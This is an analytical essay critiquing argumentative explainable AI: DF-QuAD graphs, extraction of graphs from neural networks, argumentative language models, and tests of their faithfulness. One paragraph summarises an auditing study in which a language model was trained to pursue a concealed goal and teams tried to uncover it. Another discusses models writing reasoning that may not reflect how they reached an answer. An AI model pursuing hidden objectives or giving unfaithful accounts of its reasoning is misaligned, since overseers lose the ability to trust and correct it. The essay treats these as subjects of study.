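# Criticisms and limits of Antonio Rago's argumentative explainable AI

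## How an argumentative explanation is built

Explainable AI is research that tries to show people why an AI system produced a particular output. Its best-known methods, including SHAP and LIME, use feature attribution, which estimates how much each input feature contributed to the output. They might attribute a loan refusal mostly to income and partly to length of employment. Computational argumentation, a branch of symbolic AI with roots in a 1995 paper by Phan Minh Dung, instead represents a question as a graph of arguments and calculates which to accept. An argumentative explanation of an AI decision is a graph of this kind, with the decision at its centre, connected to the reasons for and against it.

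Antonio Rago works on defining, building and evaluating explanations of this kind. He took his doctorate at Imperial College London, stayed there as a researcher until September 2025, and is now a lecturer in computer science at King's College London. He wrote most of the papers in his *Publications* with Francesca Toni and her group at Imperial, and much of the published criticism of the approach comes from the same circle.

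### The graph and its arithmetic

The argument graph is formally called a quantitative bipolar argumentation framework, or QBAF. *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (Dejl, Williams and Toni, 2026) defines it by four parts: a finite set of arguments, a set of attack links between them, a set of support links (no link can be both), and a function that gives every argument a base score between 0 and 1. The base score is an argument's strength before its attackers and supporters are taken into account. A gradual semantics is a fixed rule that computes each argument's final strength, also between 0 and 1, from the base scores and the links. An "argument" here can be a sentence, a word in the input, a feature of a film or a group of neurons.

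This work repeatedly uses a rule called DF-QuAD, which Rago, Toni and colleagues proposed in 2016 in *Discontinuity-Free Decision Support with Quantitative Argumentation Debates*. They wanted to avoid a sudden jump that an earlier rule allowed. Under that rule, an argument with very strong attackers and no supporter could have a value of 0, then rise to a fairly high value when someone added one weak supporter.

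DF-QuAD first combines an argument's attackers into a single number. If their final strengths are a₁ to aₙ, the combined attack is

A = 1 − (1 − a₁) × (1 − a₂) × … × (1 − aₙ)

or 0 if there are no attackers. The supporters give a combined support S by the same formula. Two attackers of strength 0.5 therefore combine to 0.75 and a third takes them to 0.875, each closing half of the gap that remains to 1. The rule then moves the base score b by the difference between the two sides:

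if A ≥ S, final strength = b − b × (A − S)

if S > A, final strength = b + (1 − b) × (S − A)

A stronger attack moves the score part of the way towards 0, a stronger support moves it part of the way towards 1, and a tie leaves it unchanged.

When there is more than one layer of arguments, the calculation starts with the outermost ones and works inwards. An engineering example in the 2016 paper is about how to control the ventilation in a room, and every base score is 0.5. Letting the users control it has one supporter (users will be more satisfied) and one attacker (negligent users waste energy), which cancel out, so its score stays at 0.5. The other option, a central building system, has two supporters: it saves energy, and elderly occupants need simple settings. But the point about elderly occupants has three attackers, including that the building is meant for young professionals. Together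 they lower its score to 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.875 = 0.0625. The two supporters then combine to about 0.53, and the central system ends at about 0.77. A reader who disagrees with the result can see which of the nine base scores to dispute.

Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024), in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, use the same rule to judge whether claims are true. One of their examples is the claim that Kepler's works were once banned in Spain. A language model supplied an argument for it (the works were once controversial) with a score of 0.85, and an argument against it (precise historical records are lacking) with a score of 0.70. If the claim starts at a neutral 0.5, its final strength is 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.85 − 0.70) = 0.575. This is above the system's threshold of 0.5, so the verdict is True. Rago, Čyras and Toni, in *Adapting the DF-QuAD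 Algorithm to Bipolar Argumentation*, prove that a neutral start always reduces the rule to this form, 0.5 + 0.5 × (S − A), where S is the strength of the support and A the strength of the attack.

The figure in the paper by Freedman and colleagues gives the claim a score of 0.75, not 0.575. DF-QuAD reaches 0.75 from these two arguments only if the claim's base score is about 0.71, in which case the debate would add only about 0.04. The source of the base scores therefore matters a good deal, and it is where the two ways of building a graph differ most.

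### Extracting a graph from an existing model

One way to build an argumentative explanation is to derive a graph from a model that wasn't designed for argumentation. *A Little of That Human Touch*, Rago's 2024 overview of his research programme, describes the procedure.

The first step is to pick out candidate arguments and candidate links inside the model. In a neural network, the candidate arguments might be single neurons or groups of neurons. In a system that summarises film reviews, they are features of the film, and there is a candidate link wherever one feature is part of another.

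The second step is to fix an "explanation mould", a set of conditions that define what counts as an attack and what counts as a support. Normally the links and base scores are given and a semantics computes the strengths. In extraction, the model has already produced values, such as the activation of a neuron. The researcher treats these values as if some hidden semantics had computed them, then asks which links would make sense of them. Rago, Baroni and Toni (2022), in *Explaining Causal Models with Argumentation*, call this "property inversion" and develop it for causal models, in which equations determine each variable from others. In their mould, X attacks Y for a given input if raising X never raises Y, lowering X never lowers Y, and at least one such change to X changes Y. Support is defined in the same way, but with Y moving in the same direction as X.

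The third step mechanically tests every candidate link against the mould and keeps those that pass. In the toy example, a group decides whether to enter a pizzeria. They go in if the place seems properly Italian, and it seems so only if the menu spells "margherita" correctly, rather than as "margarita", and no pizza has pineapple on it. If a restaurant meets both conditions, adding pineapple would spoil the impression, so "pineapple" attacks "Italian". A spelling mistake would spoil it too, so correct spelling supports "Italian", which in turn supports "enter". If the menu has correct spelling but also pineapple, the place won't seem Italian however "margherita" is spelled, so the link from spelling to "Italian" drops out of the graph.

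This mould has attractive properties. Once the mould and the set of arguments are settled, each input has exactly one graph, and no link in it is both an attack and a support. In a model whose variables are all true or false, flipping any argument flips whatever it points to. But if a third menu has both the spelling mistake and the pineapple, correcting either one alone leaves the impression bad, so neither link passes the test, and the graph shows no reason for the bad impression even though there are two. Rago and colleagues acknowledge that the mould does not cover cases in which several variables must change together. Such cases are not unusual in a trained network. They also say that the choice of conditions depends largely on the kind of explanation the intended users expect, so two careful designers with different users in mind could draw different graphs from the same model.

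The last step is to present the graph to the user. Rago does not think a bare graph is enough for most people. The same graph can be turned into a paragraph of text, a table, or a conversation in which the user asks why and the system steps through the links. It can also stay a graph that the user explores by clicking. In one text classifier, a filter that responds roughly to military terms attacks the classification "Business", and selecting the filter shows the words in the article that support it.

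Rago wrote in 2024 that he knew of no such representation for transformers, the architecture behind language models. In *Latent Debate* (2025), Chen, Yin and Toni built one for true-or-false questions.

### Letting the graph make the decision

The other way is to have the system decide by argument, so there is no separate model to explain. The argumentative LLM (ArgLLM) of Freedman and colleagues does this in three steps.

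A language model first writes one short argument supporting the claim and one attacking it, using a separate prompt for each. The model may give no argument if none is convincing. The smaller version of the graph contains only the claim and these two arguments. For the larger version, the model also writes one argument supporting and one attacking each of those two, which makes seven nodes including the claim.

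Second, the model scores each argument. In a new prompt, it receives the argument and the statement the argument bears on, and estimates how likely the argument is to be valid, from 0% to 100%. These estimates become the base scores. The claim can start at a neutral 0.5, as in the Kepler calculation above, or the model can score it as well.

Third, DF-QuAD computes the claim's final strength, and the claim counts as true if that strength is above 0.5. The language model has no part in this step. The paper reports that the full method's accuracy is comparable to that of chain of thought, in which a language model writes out its reasoning before answering.

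Later systems keep this basic structure but change some of its parts. *ArgLLM-App* (Dejl, Gorur and Toni, 2026) presents a web version with up to four attackers and four supporters for each argument and a slider for each base score. *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* (2026) fixes the claim's base score at 0.5, so that the arguments alone decide the verdict, and trains the model to write them, using rewards that depend on the semantics. ArgEval, which Dejl and colleagues built to recommend treatments for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour, has a language model draw up one general graph per treatment from clinical guidelines, rather than a new graph for every patient. For each patient, it then removes the arguments whose conditions do not apply.

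### What its proponents claim for it

The oldest claim for argumentative explanations is that they suit people. Rago cites the psychologists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber, who hold that human reasoning is itself argumentative, and work by Charles Antaki and Ivan Leudar suggesting that most of what people say when they explain things is argument. An explanation with reasons on both sides should then be easier to follow than a list of weights, though user studies are needed to test this. He adds that people prefer different formats, and that one kind of graph can be used for many formats and kinds of model, which regulators might welcome.

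Contestability has become the more prominent claim. It means that a person can change part of the reasoning and the decision responds in a predictable direction. *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation* (Leofante, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2024), a position paper Rago co-wrote, gives the example of a loan applicant who has taken career breaks. A feature attribution can show her that the breaks counted against her. An explanation that reveals the steps shows that the system treats any break as the end of continuous employment. If her breaks were parental leave, she can object to that rule, which is a much stronger complaint than the attribution allows.

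*Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making* (Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues, 2026) makes the fullest recent case for argumentative explanation. It proposes that a language model generate arguments, each linked to its source text, and that a deterministic solver evaluate them. Suppose a system recommends a drug because the symptoms match a condition and the drug treats that condition well. A physician who knows of a contraindication can add it as an attack on the second reason. The solver then re-evaluates all the arguments, and the recommendation may change. The paper argues that most explainable AI explains a decision after the fact, whereas this design lets people revise the reasoning itself. In an ArgLLM such a correction affects only the case at hand, while ArgEval carries it over to every later patient to whom the corrected argument applies.

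Freedman and colleagues formalise this idea. An argument is "pro" if the path from it to the claim contains an even number of attacks, and "con" if the number is odd. They prove that under DF-QuAD, raising the base score of a pro argument or adding a new one never lowers the claim's final strength, and doing the same with a con argument never raises it. In one of their examples, a user lowers the score of an attacker with faulty reasoning from 0.9 to 0.5, which correctly changes the verdict from False to True. In the Kepler case, a second attacker of 0.70 would reverse the verdict by raising the combined attack to 0.91 and lowering the claim's strength to 0.47.

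The proof rules out movement in the wrong direction but does not guarantee any movement. If an argument already has one attacker at full strength, the combined attack is 1 and further attackers change nothing. DF-QuAD therefore does not guarantee the "measurable effect" that the paper's introduction claims for any intervention, although the authors note that a different semantics, quadratic energy, satisfies a strict version of both properties.

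### Two kinds of faithfulness

Proponents also call these explanations faithful, but they use the word in two senses. Leofante and colleagues use it in the usual sense in explainable AI, where a faithful explanation reflects the true reasoning of the model it explains. This is faithfulness to the model. Freedman and colleagues mean that an ArgLLM's verdict follows from the displayed arguments and scores by a known rule, much as a decision tree's output follows from its branches. This second property, faithfulness to the procedure, holds regardless of what produced the arguments and scores.

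An argument graph extracted from a model should match that model, but a match isn't guaranteed. *Argumentative XAI* (Čyras, Rago and colleagues, 2021) separates graphs that represent a model completely from those that only approximate it. It puts a graph of PageRank, Google's formula for ranking web pages, in the first group and graphs of neural networks in the second. Someone has to check how well an approximate graph matches the network. They can test whether the two give the same outputs over many inputs, and whether altering the neurons behind one argument changes the network's output as that argument's link in the graph implies.

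An ArgLLM has the second kind by design. Anyone who knows the three numbers in the Kepler example can recompute 0.575. The result would be just as faithful to the procedure if the 0.85 and the 0.70 were random, so recomputing it doesn't show whether to believe the verdict. Useful tests would check whether the scores correspond to the truth, whether the model would give the same scores again, and whether the arguments played any part in how it arrived at those scores.

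Proponents mix the two meanings when they compare their systems with chain of thought. Dejl and colleagues reject chain of thought because it is "inaccurate in describing the true internal reasoning of models", a claim about the model, and then describe their own graphs as "faithful by construction", a claim about the procedure. By the first standard, the arguments in an ArgLLM have much the same weakness as a chain of thought, since both are text from a language model and nothing in the construction ties that text to the model's internal computation. The graph's advantage is at the last step, because an ArgLLM's answer has to follow from its graph, whereas a model can write a chain of thought and then give an answer that does not follow from it.

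## Testing an explanation extracted from a trained network

An argument graph extracted from a trained model always has the properties its designers chose, because they keep only the links that meet their conditions. Rago and colleagues acknowledge in their work on causal models that the central property is "satisfied by design". The presence of these properties is therefore no evidence that the network reaches its output by weighing the arguments in the graph.

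How damaging this is depends on what the conditions require of the model. In the pizzeria example, a link survives only if changing one variable alone changes the next, so each link accurately reports the result of a small experiment on the model. *Deep Argumentative Explanations* (Albini, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues, 2020) illustrates its framework with a much easier condition. One neuron supports another if its activation, multiplied by the weight of the connection between them, is positive, and attacks it if the product is negative. Every connection that carries any signal therefore counts as either support or attack. A network trained on shuffled labels would yield a graph just as readily as one that had learned something, and "attack" would mean only that the product was negative.

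### The reply from descriptive accuracy

Albini, Rago and colleagues (2023) address this problem in *Achieving descriptive accuracy in explanations via argumentation*. An explanation has descriptive accuracy if its contents correspond to the internal working of the system. In their example, a system predicts a patient's risk of a disease and gives a high blood test value as the explanation. The patient works to lower that value, but the prediction would have been the same if it had been low. The explanation has misled the patient even if the diagnosis is right.

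They define three versions of the property and illustrate them with a toy classifier. It predicts a drop in consumer confidence and a "problematic external event" from four facts, including a company's share price trend and the health of the housing market.

The weakest version, naive accuracy, requires that changing a cited feature alone can change the probability of the outcome. The share price doesn't affect the prediction about consumer confidence, so an explanation of that prediction can't cite it. Structural accuracy requires the links to follow the classifier's own structure. In one version of the toy example, the housing market affects the external event only through consumer confidence, so a direct link from housing to the event violates this requirement. Dialectical accuracy, the most demanding version, requires each attack or support to match a negative or positive influence in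 the classifier.

The paper proves that LIME and SHAP are not guaranteed to satisfy any of the three conditions, and its experiments found frequent violations. Its own argumentative method satisfies all three by construction. This answers the objection, because the conditions now concern the classifier's behaviour and not just the look of the graph. But the same people devised the conditions and the method that meets them, and the conditions cover discrete probabilistic classifiers, mainly Bayesian networks and chains of simpler classifiers. The variables in these models already have names. In a chain, each component can stay a black box, since the structural check concerns only the connections between components. These results therefore do not show that the label someone gives a group of hidden neurons in a deep network is correct.

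Descriptive accuracy is also a poor measure of what an explanation leaves out. In 2022, Nico Potyka, Xiang Yin and Francesca Toni distinguished correctness from completeness. An explanation is correct if every influence it shows is real, and complete if it shows every real influence. A graph with no links is therefore correct, and the graph for the pizzeria menu with both a spelling mistake and pineapple came close to that, since neither fault had a link. A feature that raises the output for some changes and lowers it for others is neither an attacker nor a supporter under that mould, so a correct graph has to omit it, however much it matters.

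### An exact graph, and a readable one

For one family of networks, there is a way to avoid the problem of a poor match altogether. In 2021 Potyka showed how to rewrite a multilayer perceptron, a network of fully connected layers, as an argument graph with nothing lost. With the common logistic activation, a neuron computes

activation = φ(bias + w₁a₁ + … + wₙaₙ), where φ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here a₁ to aₙ are the activations of the neurons feeding into the neuron, and w₁ to wₙ are the connection weights. The neuron can be treated as an argument whose base score is φ(bias), the value it would have with no input. Connections with positive weights are supports and those with negative weights are attacks. If this formula replaces DF-QuAD as the gradual semantics, each argument's final strength equals its neuron's activation.

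The graph is then completely faithful to the network but no easier to understand, because it is exactly as large and dense. Two adjacent layers of 500 neurons have 250,000 links between them. As Gould and Toni (2026) point out in *Deep Arguing*, the translation also doesn't show what a hidden neuron stands for.

In *SpArX*, Ayoobi, Potyka and Toni (2023) shrink the network before translating it into a graph. They group neurons with similar activations in each hidden layer and merge each group into one neuron by averaging biases and weights. The translation is still exact, but it represents the smaller network rather than the original. They therefore compare the outputs of the two networks and, to measure structural faithfulness, compare each merged neuron's activation with those of the neurons it replaced. SpArX was more faithful than LIME and a pruning method called HAP on networks of up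 to five layers of 500 neurons. That was a useful result in 2023, but LIME does not represent hidden layers, and the networks were small even then. A follow-up, *ILLC* (2025), compresses the network layer by layer to improve structural faithfulness.

Some of the most telling evidence against SpArX comes from Toni's own group. In a 2025 workshop paper, *On the Impact of Sparsification on Quantitative Argumentative Explanations in Neural Networks*, Peacock, Mansi and colleagues tested whether the important parts of the full graph remain important after merging. They scored each argument by how sensitive the output is to its base score, and each link by the share of the output attributed to it, then compared the scores before and after merging.

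The ranking of arguments was preserved fairly well. Rank correlations stayed above 0.7 on all four datasets, although with 90% of the neurons merged away, only about half of the top ten arguments stayed in the top ten on three of them. The ranking of links was preserved much less well. Between 23% and 62% of the top ten links stayed in the top ten, and the reported general level was around 30%. In 12 of the 16 conditions, the most important link fell out of the top ten more than half the time. These networks had only one or two hidden layers of 2 to 10 neurons, because scoring the links of larger networks took too long.

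Losing information about links matters because they are the main thing an argument graph offers that a list of feature weights doesn't. The result may be partly due to how Peacock and colleagues averaged the scores of merged links, and they suggest trying other methods.

Another experiment in the paper concerns contestability. A method that Rago co-wrote calculates how the link weights must change for the output to reach a desired strength. Peacock and colleagues computed such a change on the small graph, divided it equally among the original connections, and applied it to the full network. The output usually moved closer to the target, but it reached the target in only 2% to 21% of cases, depending on the dataset and the amount of merging. They suspect that the equal division caused the misses. A person who corrects the readable graph can't yet assume that the same correction will work on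 the network.

### Two agents arguing over an image

In *Free Argumentative Exchanges for Explaining Image Classifiers*, Kori, Rago and Toni (2025) worked with two larger networks, ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121. These are standard image classifiers with roughly 11 million and 8 million parameters. The paper's method, FAX, presents the explanation as a debate.

The researchers first learn a "codebook" of typical internal features for each class and train a surrogate classifier to reproduce the original classifier's predictions from these features. Two agents then argue about each image. The proponent defends the class that the classifier ranked first, and the opponent argues for the class it ranked second. They take turns, each putting forward one feature from its own class's codebook.

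Each agent also has a private classifier. The agent records the other side's feature as a support if it raises the classifier's confidence in the predicted class, and as an attack if it lowers it. The agents can disagree about whether the same feature is a support or an attack, which is what "free" in the name refers to. The debate stops when the agents agree or when new features add little. During training, each agent is rewarded for confidence in its own side.

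The tests used photographs of animal faces (AFHQ) and human faces (FFHQ), with three versions of each classifier. One was trained on correct labels ("fair"), one was trained with 10% of its labels switched at random ("biased"), and one was untrained, with random weights. The tests measured faithfulness in two ways, under names that Potyka, Yin and Toni had used for something else. "Correctness" is how often the surrogate, given the features of an image, produces the true label. "Completeness" is how often the surrogate, given the features from the debate, produces the original classifier's prediction. The baselines were the attribution methods Grad-CAM, DeepLIFT, LIME and a version of SHAP.

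| DenseNet-121 classifier | Its own accuracy | Correctness: FAX / best baseline | Completeness: FAX / best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| FFHQ, fair | 0.92 | 0.96 / 0.77 | 0.96 / 0.74 |
| FFHQ, biased | 0.61 | 0.91 / 0.50 | 1.00 / 0.48 |
| FFHQ, random | 0.48 | 0.53 / 0.58 | 0.97 / 0.41 |
| AFHQ, fair | 0.96 | 0.78 / 0.75 | 0.99 / 0.70 |
| AFHQ, biased | 0.47 | 0.71 / 0.48 | 0.91 / 0.47 |
| AFHQ, random | 0.32 | 0.55 / 0.32 | 0.72 / 0.36 |

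FAX scores highest on correctness in nearly every comparison, but correctness is the wrong measure because a faithful explanation of a bad classifier should reproduce its mistakes. For the biased human-face classifier, the surrogate is right 91% of the time and the classifier only 61%. If both figures use the same labels, the two must disagree on at least 30% of the images. For the fair animal-face classifier, the surrogate is less accurate than the classifier, at 78% compared with 96%, so by the same reasoning they must disagree on at least 18%.

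Completeness is closer to what a reader wants, since it compares the explanation with the classifier's own output. But the comparison between FAX and the attribution methods is uneven, because only FAX includes a surrogate trained to copy the classifier. Matching outputs is also a modest achievement, since FAX scores 0.97 even on a network with random weights, which has learned nothing about faces. The paper reports no experiment that alters a feature inside the original classifier to see whether the prediction changes as the debate implies.

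The debates mostly end without agreement. On the fair DenseNet-121 classifiers, the agents reached consensus on 24% of animal faces and 42% of human faces. Kori and colleagues treat high consensus as a warning sign that information has leaked between the classes' features, and they found more consensus in the biased classifiers. They also conclude that proponents persuade less often when the classifier is random, but their figures don't consistently support this. For animal faces with DenseNet-121, the persuasion rate is 0.77 for the random classifier and 0.27 for the fair one.

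### Building the argument into the classifier

None of these networks is a transformer. Rago noted this gap, which *Latent Debate* has begun to fill, and Kori and colleagues list transformers as future work. Rago suggested that putting an argumentative "wrapper" around a language model might be simpler, and an ArgLLM does roughly this.

Gould and Toni, working without Rago, take another approach. Deep Arguing builds argumentation into the classifier from the start, so there is no finished network to reverse-engineer. Its arguments are training examples, which can support others with the same label and attack those with different labels. A new, unlabelled case attacks the examples that are irrelevant to it. Each class has a target argument, and the classifier predicts the class whose target ends up strongest. Neural networks supply the base scores and link weights, and training adjusts them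 through the argument graph.

Deep Arguing loses little accuracy compared with an ordinary network that uses the same feature extractor. Across nine datasets, it scored higher on four and at most about 1.2 points lower on four others. On the ninth, a chess dataset, its F1 score (a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms) was 75.9, compared with 82.4 for the ordinary network. However, some of the ordinary networks were weak baselines. The one for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, averaged 93.5, while simple networks have long exceeded 99% accuracy on it.

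Deep Arguing is faithful to the procedure because its prediction follows from the graph. In one example, the system classifies a picture as a ship. The graph shows that the new picture attacks nearly all the trucks as irrelevant, along with one ship photographed from above. It does not show why the network found those pictures irrelevant, because that judgement comes from learned features that remain opaque. The example also displays only two of the ten classes and hides every link weaker than 0.25. The reader therefore sees only part of the graph that produces the decision, which brings back a milder form of the trade-off between size and accuracy.

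### Feature attribution as rival and ingredient

Proponents often present argument graphs as an advance on feature attribution, and the results on descriptive accuracy are the best support for this. The other comparisons are harder to interpret. Rago reports that graphs extracted from classifiers showed advantages over SHAP "in certain conditions", but these graphs, like SHAP, describe only how inputs relate to outputs. In *Reward Design for Justifiable Sequential Decision-Making* (2024), a judge was more accurate when given evidence chosen by agents trained to debate than when given the six features SHAP ranked highest, with which its accuracy was about 70%. This tests whether the evidence is useful, not whether it is faithful to the model, because evidence can help a judge without describing how the system reached its decision.

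Some argumentative methods rely on attribution. In *Deep Argumentative Explanations*, one version takes the strength of each argument from LRP, which passes a prediction backwards through the network and divides the credit at each layer. Another uses Grad-CAM, which relies on gradients. The graph adds intermediate steps and a format people can question, but the argument strengths are only as good as the attribution method used to calculate them. Ayoobi, Potyka and Toni, who work in the same field, similarly find it hard to establish how faithful LRP-based graphs are.

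*A Causal Argumentation Method for Explainability of Machine Learning Models* (2026) validates its explanations by their agreement with pruned decision trees and with SHAP, an attribution method. If SHAP misdescribes a model, an explanation that agrees with it will too. The paper leaves measuring fidelity to the model, and testing whether explanations change properly when features do, to future work.

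### The comparison with mechanistic interpretability

Mechanistic interpretability is a more direct competitor to argumentative explanation because it also aims to describe the steps inside a network. Its researchers look for internal features and the circuits that connect them, then change those features and observe the effect on the output.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, applied this to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model. Given a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated features for Texas on the way to the answer, Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, the answer changed to Sacramento, as expected from the proposed circuit. If the answer had stayed the same, that would have been evidence against the circuit.

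SpArX and FAX can closely match the network's outputs without passing this kind of test. Peacock and colleagues came closest to running one when they tried to carry corrections from the small graph to the full network, but most of those corrections missed their target.

Safety researchers have also tested mechanistic methods. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a concealed goal and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, all with access to the model's internals and its training data. Their methods included interpretability tools, searches of the training data and ordinary questioning of the model, so their success can't be credited to interpretability alone.

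This approach also has serious gaps. Lindsey and colleagues found that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They traced circuits in a more interpretable substitute that approximates the original model, then pruned the circuits and grouped features by hand to make them readable. Merged neurons raise a similar problem. The method also does not explain how the model decides which earlier words to attend to. The advantage of mechanistic interpretability is that its researchers routinely check their explanations against the original model.

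The published comparisons described here test argument graphs against attribution and pruning, but not against circuits in the same network. Rago mentions an image-classification comparison with a 2018 method by Chris Olah and colleagues, an early example of this kind of research. He notes that the position of the extracted arguments in the image had less influence in the argumentative version, but gives no measure of which version was more faithful. A direct test would be feasible on a small network. Researchers could use each method to predict how switching off a particular group of neurons would change the output, then switch off the group and check the predictions. SpArX already divides a network into such groups.

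## Testing a language model that decides by argument

DF-QuAD computes an ArgLLM's verdict from the graph of arguments and their scores, so the graph can't misrepresent how the verdict was calculated. But the graph doesn't explain why the language model wrote one argument rather than another, or why it scored one at 0.85 and the other at 0.70.

### The comparison with chain of thought

Chain of thought guarantees less because a language model generates its reasoning and answer in one stream of text, as Freedman and colleagues point out. Dejl and colleagues also cite evidence that models leave out factors that affected their answers.

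An ArgLLM's arguments could be just as poor a guide to the model's internal reasoning. Freedman and colleagues reply that the graph is the decision procedure, just as a decision tree's rules are. That is true of the last step, but a decision tree for loans starts from facts such as income, which someone can look up, while an ArgLLM starts from numbers that a language model made up. The model is also given the claim when it scores an argument, so if it has already judged the claim false, it could give the supporting argument a low score. The graph would then justify a decision the model had already made, which is the usual complaint about chain of thought. Researchers could test for this by replacing an argument with an irrelevant one and checking whether the argument's score drops.

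The chain of thought that Freedman and colleagues tested was also closer to an ArgLLM than the contrast suggests. They passed the model's written reasoning back to it in a fresh context and took the answer from there. In both systems, the model wrote text and a separate step turned it into a verdict, but in an ArgLLM this step is a fixed formula that a reader can check.

In the opinion paper *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) doubt that models can report their own reasoning at all. They argue that a model explains itself by the same process that produced its answer, and has no access to how that process worked. They also cite studies in which people found such explanations persuasive even when the answer was wrong. They suggest that people weigh the explanations as arguments and make the decision themselves. An ArgLLM presents its arguments in a form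 that suits this use, but it also gives its own verdict.

### How much the claim's own score decides

Whether the claim starts at a neutral 0.5 or at the model's own estimate looks like a minor setting, but it can settle the verdict. If the claim's base score is b and the attack is stronger than the support by D, the claim's final strength is b × (1 − D). The system rejects the claim if the result is 0.5 or less, which means that

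D ≥ 1 − 0.5 / b

When a claim starts at a neutral score, the stronger side wins, however small its margin. A claim that starts at 0.8 is judged false only if attack exceeds support by at least 0.375. With an attacker at 0.9 and a supporter at 0.6, for example, a neutral claim ends at 0.35 and is judged false, while a claim that started at 0.8 ends at 0.56 and is judged true.

No number of new attackers aimed at the Kepler claim could have changed the verdict. Combined attack can never exceed 1 and the supporter has a strength of 0.85, so the attack can be at most 0.15 stronger than the support. The claim, with its implied starting score of about 0.71, would still end at about 0.60. To change the verdict, a user would have had to weaken the supporter or lower the claim's own score. In the same figure, the model answers False when asked directly. If it did score the claim at 0.71, the change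 to True came mostly from asking for a number, since the arguments added only about 0.04.

Freedman and colleagues' results suggest this is a general pattern. They tested seven language models on three sets of 500 claims, half of them true. TruthfulClaim contains common misconceptions, StrategyClaim needs several steps of reasoning, and MedClaim comes from medical exam questions. They also ran GPT-4o, a larger OpenAI model from 2024, on MedClaim. The four ArgLLM variants combine a neutral or estimated claim score with one or two layers of arguments. In the table below, "confidence alone" means the model scored the claim without arguments.

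| Model and dataset | Direct question | Chain of thought | Confidence alone | Neutral claim score, 1 / 2 layers | Estimated claim score, 1 / 2 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral, TruthfulClaim | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.72 / 0.72 | 0.81 / 0.78 |
| GPT-4o mini, StrategyClaim | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.66 / 0.67 | 0.74 / 0.75 |
| Mistral, MedClaim | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.50 / 0.51 | 0.53 / 0.52 |
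| GPT-4o, MedClaim | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.74 / 0.76 | 0.83 / 0.80 |

With arguments, Mixtral's accuracy on TruthfulClaim rose from 0.77 to 0.81, although with 500 claims each figure has a standard error of about two percentage points. Over all 22 pairings of model and dataset, accuracy with one layer of arguments and an estimated claim score was on average only about 0.3 points higher than with confidence alone. It rose in ten pairings, fell in six and stayed the same in six. By contrast, replacing the neutral claim score with an estimated one added nearly 6 points on average.

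*Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification Methods in Argumentative Large Language Models* (Zhou, Dejl and colleagues, 2025), which Rago co-wrote, unintentionally provides a sharper demonstration. It compares several ways of scoring arguments, including one called Eccentricity that worked badly. With GPT-4o mini on TruthfulClaim, a neutral claim score and one layer of arguments, Eccentricity gave an accuracy of 0.51, about chance. When the model also estimated the claim's score, accuracy rose to 0.72. The argument scores were still close to useless, so the improvement came from the claim's score. A user would have seen a graph with reasons on both sides and a verdict that was usually right, and could easily have concluded that the reasons explained the verdict.

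The designer therefore has to trade accuracy against explanation. When the claim starts at 0.5, the displayed arguments decide the verdict, but the untrained systems lose accuracy. Having the model score the claim recovers most of that accuracy, but this score often settles the verdict and comes with no reasons.

### Whether the argument scores mean anything

Zhou and colleagues mainly wanted to find the best way to score arguments. An ArgLLM normally prompts the model for a number. The three alternatives generate ten outputs from the model and estimate its uncertainty from how much those outputs vary in meaning. Prompting for a number was the most accurate method in 25 of 36 configurations (three datasets, three models and the four ArgLLM variants) and not significantly worse than the best in the other 11. The models were small, and each experiment ran once. The alternatives also needed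 an extra step to convert their outputs to a scale from 0 to 1, which may have reduced their accuracy.

This is good evidence that the simple method beats three complicated ones, but not that its scores are accurate. Nobody had labelled the arguments as good or bad, so Zhou and colleagues judged the scores by whether the final verdicts were right.

Outside evidence suggests that the scores are systematically biased. In *ARGORA*, Jin, Kim and colleagues (2026) present a system, built mainly at KAIST in South Korea, in which several language-model "experts" propose answers and argue about them. They observed that models favour the extreme scores 0 and 1 and also tend to score high, often giving 0.8 or more whatever the argument's quality. They offer this as a reason for their design but give no measurements of it.

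Either habit would cause problems for DF-QuAD. An attacker with a score of 1 makes every other attacker irrelevant. Generous scores give the claim's own starting score more influence on the result. If both arguments in a one-layer graph score between 0.8 and 1, their scores differ by at most 0.2, and a claim that starts above 0.625 always ends above 0.5 and is accepted. ARGORA instructs the model to treat 0.5 as the normal score for an adequate argument, and averages separate scores for relevance, evidence and logic.

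With these changes, arguments seem to help. Jin and colleagues compared the answer with the highest base score to the answer that won after the argument graphs were evaluated, which is the right way to find out what the arguments add. Using GPT-4o mini, they found that when the experts disagreed, the graphs corrected more errors than they introduced on six of seven benchmarks. ARGORA's accuracy on TruthfulQA, the source of TruthfulClaim, was 0.88, compared with 0.83 for the best baseline. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, a majority vote of three direct answers did slightly better than ARGORA (0.82 to 0.81). The experts also review and rebut each other's arguments, so part of the gain may come from the extra computation.

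*Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation*, which members of Toni's group wrote without Rago, contains some of the least favorable evidence on untrained scores. They had Qwen3-8B, a small open model, write any number of arguments for and against each claim. They then compared using the model's own scores with giving every argument 0.5, so that only the number of arguments on each side mattered. On AVeriTeC, a set of real-world claims, the model's scores raised accuracy from 0.405 to 0.406. On the other test set they raised it from 0.555 to 0.585, and the confidence intervals overlap.

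The same paper measured how much a score changes when someone rewords the argument without changing its meaning. The average variance was 0.013, which is a standard deviation of about 0.11. In the Kepler example, the two arguments' scores differ by only 0.15. If Mixtral's scores vary as much as Qwen's, rewording both arguments could reverse a verdict that started from 0.5.

### Training the model to argue

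Inference-time argumentation (ITA), the method that paper introduces, is the best solution so far to these problems. It trains the model to score arguments while keeping the claim's starting strength fixed at 0.5. For each training claim, DF-QuAD uses the scores to compute a final strength. The training procedure compares this strength with the correct value (1 for true, 0 for false and 0.5 for uncertain) and adjusts the scorer to reduce the error. This works because DF-QuAD is differentiable, so one can calculate how a small change in any score would affect the result.

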